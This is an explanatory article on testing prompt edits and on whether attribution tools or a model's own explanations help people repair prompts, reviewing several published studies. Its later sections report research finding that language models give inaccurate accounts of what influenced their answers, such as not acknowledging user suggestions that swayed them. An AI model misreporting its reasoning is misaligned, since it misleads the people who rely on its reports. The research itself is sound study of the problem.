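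The development questions can't serve as the final test either. Suppose the engineer tries 20 useless edits, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The more edits an engineer or an automatic system tries, the more important it is to test the chosen edit on questions that weren't used to choose it.

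### Why one reply per question is not enough

Sampled replies vary by chance, which can look like an effect of the edit. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of answering each of the 50 questions correctly under both prompts. With one reply per question under each prompt, on average two or three questions would still appear fixed and two or three broken.

The shop can reduce this noise by generating ten replies to each question with each prompt and counting the question as right if at least eight are correct. In the same example, the expected number of falsely broken questions falls from 2.4 to about 0.6. The comparison takes 1,000 replies. The sample size for the McNemar test is still 50, because ten replies to one question give little information about how the model responds to other customers.

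A question can count as right under both prompts even if the new prompt answers it less reliably. For example, a customer asking for a refund on day 12 might get the right answer ten times out of ten with the old prompt but eight times with the new one. The shop should check the share of right answers for each question as well as the total number of questions counted as right, since wrongly refusing two in ten customers who are entitled to a refund would be a serious problem.

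### Finding what the edit broke

A better total can hide regressions, which are questions that the old prompt answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Learning from Prompt itself* calls their share drift:

drift = broken questions / questions that were right before = 2/31 = 6.5%

HAPO can stop its search when drift exceeds 10%. The refund edit's overall drift is below that limit, but both questions it broke came from customers within the 30-day window. Among those customers, drift is 2/19, or 10.5%, and accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

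An edit that fixed 18 questions and broke five would also produce 44 right answers. The McNemar test would still give a low p-value of 0.011, but drift would be 16%. The test measures whether fixes outnumber regressions by more than chance would explain, so a significant result doesn't show that an edit is safe.

The broken replies can suggest the next edit. The prompt's only worked example now shows a refund being refused, which may make the model refuse too readily. The shop could add a second example in which a customer on day 12 gets a refund. It would then need new held-out questions, because the two regressions influenced the second edit.

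Even if none of the 31 questions had shown a regression, the true regression rate could still be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. When a particular mistake would be serious, such as refusing refunds to customers entitled to them, the shop should write extra questions about that case. With 100 such questions and no regressions, the upper limit would fall to about 3%.

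## Whether attributions help people repair prompts

The trial that would isolate the value of attribution, by comparing real, shuffled and no scores, can also use human editors. The shuffled scores could be shown to them as highlights in random places. This control is especially important with people because any highlighting might lead someone to read more slowly or reconsider a line they had skipped. The three sets of results below are invented, and each number is the average count of right answers to 50 new questions after the repair.

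| No highlights | Random highlights | Real scores | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | 43 | The scores help people find better edits |
| 38 | 43 | 43 | Highlights help, but it doesn't matter where they fall |
| 38 | 33 | 38 | Random highlights mislead people, and real scores add nothing |

Only the random highlights distinguish the top two rows, and without the group that saw no highlights, the bottom row would look like evidence that the scores help. The papers that introduced Sequence Salience and PromptExp, two attribution tools for prompts, offer much weaker evidence than a comparison with both controls.

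### Repairs by an imagined developer

Tenney and colleagues illustrate Sequence Salience with case studies about an imagined developer who uses small Gemma models. In the restaurant prompt, the heat map shades a correct line of a worked example, and the developer notices that the next line wrongly recommends onion soup to someone who dislikes onions, probably because of a copy-paste error. The developer corrects it and reruns the prompt, but the paper doesn't print the new reply. The prompt has only three worked examples, so many people would probably find the mistake by rereading.

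The developer then adds two principles to the prompt, one of which requires the recommendation to be clear about dietary restrictions. The model now answers "Not suitable for you", and the map gives this principle a high score. Correcting the worked example alone might have produced the same answer, but the case study doesn't test the correction and the new principles separately.

In the arithmetic case, the model chose the right numbers for a school mathematics problem but miscalculated the result. The map spread its scores evenly over the earlier answers in the prompt. The developer removed the dataset's calculation annotations, which spell out each sum, suspecting that they were distracting the model. The new map concentrated on the numbers the model needed, as the developer had hoped, but the model still got the answer wrong.

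An engineer who judged this edit by the map would have counted it as a success. The outcome fits Tenney and colleagues' own concession that most attribution methods don't causally predict a model's behaviour. The developer in their example concludes that the model is bad at arithmetic and may need a calculator, a repair the wrong result already suggested.

### What developers said about PromptExp

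Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PromptExp*, tested their scores on a model before showing them to people. The version they preferred masks one token at a time, generates a new reply and scores the token by how much the reply's meaning changes. They had two models classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, then replaced some of the words with random ones and counted how often the answer flipped:

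| Model | Flips after replacing the highest-scoring words | Flips after replacing the lowest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 8% |

The scores clearly contain information about the answer. But the lowest-scoring words are an easy baseline to beat, because replacing randomly chosen words would hit some important ones and flip the answer more often. When the instruction scored higher than the film sentence, the software replaced words in the instruction, so some answers may have flipped only because the model could no longer follow the instruction.

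In another test, closer to prompt editing, they added "Give a short answer" to prompts and checked whether the instruction's score predicted how much shorter the reply became. The correlation was 0.33 for Llama 2 and 0.20 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.12 on both models for scores from the rest of the prompt. The scores therefore only weakly predicted how strongly the instruction would work.

Ten professional developers then tried the tool. They had 20 minutes for all the tasks, and one of the researchers was there to help.

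| Task | Average rating out of 5 | Favourable ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an explanation is reasonable and accurate | 4.2 | 42 of 50 |
| Judge whether an explanation helps to understand a wrong classification | 3.82 | 27 of 40 |
| Shorten a programming prompt with the help of an explanation | 4.2 | 16 of 20 |

Every participant saw the explanations, so there was no control group. The ratings for the top row measure plausibility, since the developers had no way of knowing which words had driven the output. The average rating dropped to 3.5 for a 33-word prompt, which is short compared with most prompts in commercial use. One participant said the results become hard to interpret when a prompt has many tokens.

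One of the misclassified sentences was "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it", which the model had classified as positive. The map emphasised "fun movie", and seven of the ten developers found this helpful. Someone who knew only the sentence and the wrong answer could have guessed that those words caused the error. The developers didn't have to correct the error, so their ratings don't show whether the map would have led to a better prompt.

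Shortening was the only task in which people edited prompts, and one edit shows how a low score can mislead. The prompt asked for a Python function that checks whether all the characters in a string are different, without using augmented assignment (shorthand such as `x += 1`). A participant deleted the rule against augmented assignment because it had a low score, even though the prompt's author had included it on purpose. Dong and colleagues report this as an example of successful compression, but they measured how helpful the participants found the tool, not whether code from the shortened prompts still met the original requirements.

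*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen et al., 2025) discusses the same problem. When a requirement has a negligible score, the developer has to inspect the code to see whether the model ignored the requirement or met it without needing to be told.

FeatureSHAP estimates Shapley values for meaningful parts of a prompt, such as the task description or a constraint. In a survey by its developers, 37 professionals who regularly use language models for programming considered the explanations meaningful and reported more confidence when judging the model's output. However, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* showed that confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy in this setting.

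One PromptExp participant, a developer, wanted to see the replies that the model gave when the tool changed the prompt. Showing them seems a simple improvement, because the tool already generates them to calculate the scores it displays as shades of colour. Someone repairing the refund prompt would learn more from "Without this line, the model answers No" than from a dark highlight.

### Controlled studies with older classifiers

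Some earlier experiments did include a control group. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2022) asked people to edit hotel reviews so that a classifier became less confident in its prediction that a review was genuine or fake. During a practice phase, some participants saw explanations of the classifier's decisions and others did not.

When the classifier was a simple one that adds up a weight for each word, people who had seen the weights reduced its confidence more than the control group did. When it was BERT, popular attribution methods for individual reviews helped people no more than having no explanation. However, people managed to manipulate BERT after seeing word weights from a simple model trained to imitate it.

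The explanations that worked described how the classifier treated words across many reviews, while a heat map describes one decision. If the same holds for prompts, people may learn more from the average effect of each line over many customer questions than from a heat map of one wrong reply. But the participants were trying to change the verdict on one text, which is easier than writing instructions that work on new inputs.

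In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who don't know what fault to look for. They trained image classifiers to rely on a planted, misleading clue and checked whether explanations would reveal it. The methods were ineffective when the user didn't know the clue in advance, especially if the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a clue that the classifier didn't use.

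The result raises a problem for prompt debugging, even though a faulty line in a prompt is easier to find than a blurred background because anyone can read it. If an attribution map convinces only people who already suspect the worked example, it adds little, because they could delete the example and rerun the prompt.

### How highlights change what people edit

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested highlighting with thirty programmers. Each corrected three flawed programs written by a language model, with a limit of ten minutes per program. They corrected one program without highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which the model had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about 200 characters in total.

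| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens that others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Other tokens changed | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% |

People took less time when highlights marked tokens that others had changed than when they marked low-probability tokens. Compared with no highlights, highlighting the changed tokens led people to add significantly less code, but the time saving was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed look large but were not statistically significant (p = 0.145). Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit over showing no highlights.

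The 64.7% figure overstates how much the highlights influenced people. The highlights marked tokens that earlier programmers had changed without any highlights, so people would have made many of those edits anyway. The smaller amount of added code is better evidence that the highlights made the edits more focused.

These highlights marked the model's output, not its prompt, so the experiment is only an analogy for attribution. An attribution score resembles the low-probability highlights more than the useful ones, because it describes something about the model's calculation and doesn't identify a mistake.

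Accurate highlights also carry a risk, as one of the programs shows. The program converted numbers to base 7 but added an unwanted "0" to each result. The highlight marked exactly that "0", and deleting it made the program pass every test the programmers could run. The program would still have failed on a special case the tests didn't cover. Similarly, an engineer who corrects a highlighted line of a prompt may stop before checking what the edit broke.

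### How well people do without attributions

How much attributions help depends on how well people repair prompts without them. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people, nearly all graduate students, to write prompts that made GPT-4o rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. With no answer key, the participants read some of the model's ratings after each version and revised the prompt at least four times. At the end, each participant rated 50 other tweets by hand, and the researchers checked every version of the prompt against these ratings.

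After four revisions, accuracy had risen for nine participants, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. The average went from 54.2% to 55.3%, which is not a reliable improvement. One tweet changes a participant's accuracy by two percentage points, so some of the individual changes may be noise.

Reading more output may have helped. By the end of the session, six of the ten participants who received 50 rated tweets per round had improved, compared with three of the ten who received ten tweets. With so few people, this gap could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.37 in an exact test). If the effect is real, it suggests that engineers could benefit from reading more of the model's replies, which requires no attribution method.

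Eight participants also saw the model's written explanation for each rating. Only two of them improved, compared with seven of the other twelve. This gap could also be chance (p = 0.20), and the groups weren't fully comparable. The other twelve included two people who could have used the explanations but turned them off or never used them. The people who saw explanations also started with higher accuracy, 59% against 51%, so they had less room to improve.

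People who saw the explanations revised their labelling rules less, and their final ratings of the tweets agreed more with each other, which could explain a harmful effect. He and colleagues suspect that the explanations led people to adopt the model's judgement when they should have been correcting it. A heat map that shades a sensible-looking line could similarly lead someone to leave a faulty prompt alone, though the effect would probably be weaker.

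Prompt debugging is usually easier than this task. The shop knows that "Yes" is wrong for day 40, while the participants had to decide what each tweet's rating should be as they went. He and colleagues recommend labelling at least a small set of examples by hand before revising a prompt. They also tried automatic prompt optimisation, but it did not reliably improve results with so few labelled examples.

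The results can also be used to estimate how large a proper trial would need to be. Suppose 45% of people improve a prompt without help, as in this study, and attribution scores raise that to 65%. Researchers would need about 96 people in each group, or almost 290 across the three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Having each person repair several prompts, and measuring the gain in accuracy instead of counting who improved, would reduce that number. A trial with only ten people per group would probably miss a benefit that most teams would want.

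### Asking the model which part mattered

An engineer can also ask the model which part of the prompt determined its output. This takes one extra message and works with closed models. Two studies from 2026 compared models' answers to this question with the results of removing the text.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, divided prompts into three parts, removed each part in turn and recorded which removal changed the model's answer most often. They separately asked the model which part had mattered most. One prompt asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people would need to finish a jigsaw puzzle, and told it to give a smaller number than it calculated. The model ignored that instruction and gave the correct answer, 1, in all five samples. Removing the instruction changed none of the answers, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed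 all of them, usually to 60, the number of minutes.

When asked for an explanation, the model cited the instruction to give a smaller number. This was plausible but mistaken, because the instruction stands out and would matter to a model that obeyed it. The shop's staff would make the same kind of mistake if they blamed the 30-day rule for the refund.

Models can also mispredict which of two conflicting statements in a prompt they will follow. In one problem, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times Grace's weight, which comes to 498 pounds. The researchers added a note giving his recorded weight as 497. Both models tested had predicted that they would ignore the note, but it changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten samples and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten.

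Six leading models, including these three, averaged 0.81 out of 1 when asked to name the most influential part. High scores are easier to get than this suggests, because the scoring accepts any part that ties for the largest effect, and always naming the same part can also earn a fairly high score. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best fixed guess. Across nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, the best of 18 models beat the best fixed guess by 0.147 on average.

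They also found no consistent evidence that a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. After similar training, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself, although self-prediction did have an advantage in one other pair of models. Asking the model that failed may therefore be much like asking any capable model to read the prompt and guess, so its answer is only a suggestion to test.

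In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven leading models questions that came with an answer suggested by the user. The models ended each reply with a line saying what information they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer the first time but at most once in the four repeats.

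Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of the influential suggestions and wrongly credited 65% of the non-influential ones, so its statements depended little on whether the suggestion had mattered. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66 across the eleven models, and random guessing scores 0.50. If the refund model doesn't mention the worked example, the engineer learns almost nothing about whether the example caused the error.

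Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on statements corrected to match the removal results, which raised their balanced accuracy from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training on shuffled statements left accuracy at chance, so the models had learned more than the format. One trained model was still wrong in about one in six cases, mostly because it confused agreeing with a suggestion with depending on it. Training only on users' suggestions also worsened reports about other kinds of information. A business that rents a model usually can't train it this way.

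Zeng and colleagues also tested whether such reports lead to better prompts, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the prompt engineer. A second model followed deliberately confusing instructions to rate chatbot replies for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Over five rounds, Opus revised the instructions after seeing either examples of the second model's ratings alongside the correct ones, or that model's own account of how it decided on its ratings. The researchers then tested the final instructions on 75 new replies for each quality.

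For every model without special training, the model's self-report led to worse instructions than the examples did. According to Zeng and colleagues, the models named conflicts in the instructions that had not affected their ratings, so Opus corrected the wrong things. Training the models to predict their own behaviour reversed this result for the best version of each of three open models. But the researchers chose the version, out of 13, with the largest advantage for self-reports, which exaggerates the benefit. They describe the effects as small and dependent on the setting.

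Here are the errors from one run of the verbosity task, measured as the average squared difference from human ratings:

| Model that gave the ratings | Opus saw examples | Opus saw the model's own account |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, without special training | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained to predict its own output | 2.80 | 0.61 |

Training made the model's account more useful than examples, but the lowest error in the table came from the ordinary model with examples. In the runs based on the model's account, Opus saw the overall accuracy but no individual examples, while an engineer would normally have both. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an account helps someone who already has examples.

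Researchers could use the same set-up to compare Opus's prompt revisions when it is given real attribution scores, shuffled scores or none, as long as it saw the examples in every case. This would cost far less than recruiting 290 people, but scores that help Opus revise a prompt might not help a person.
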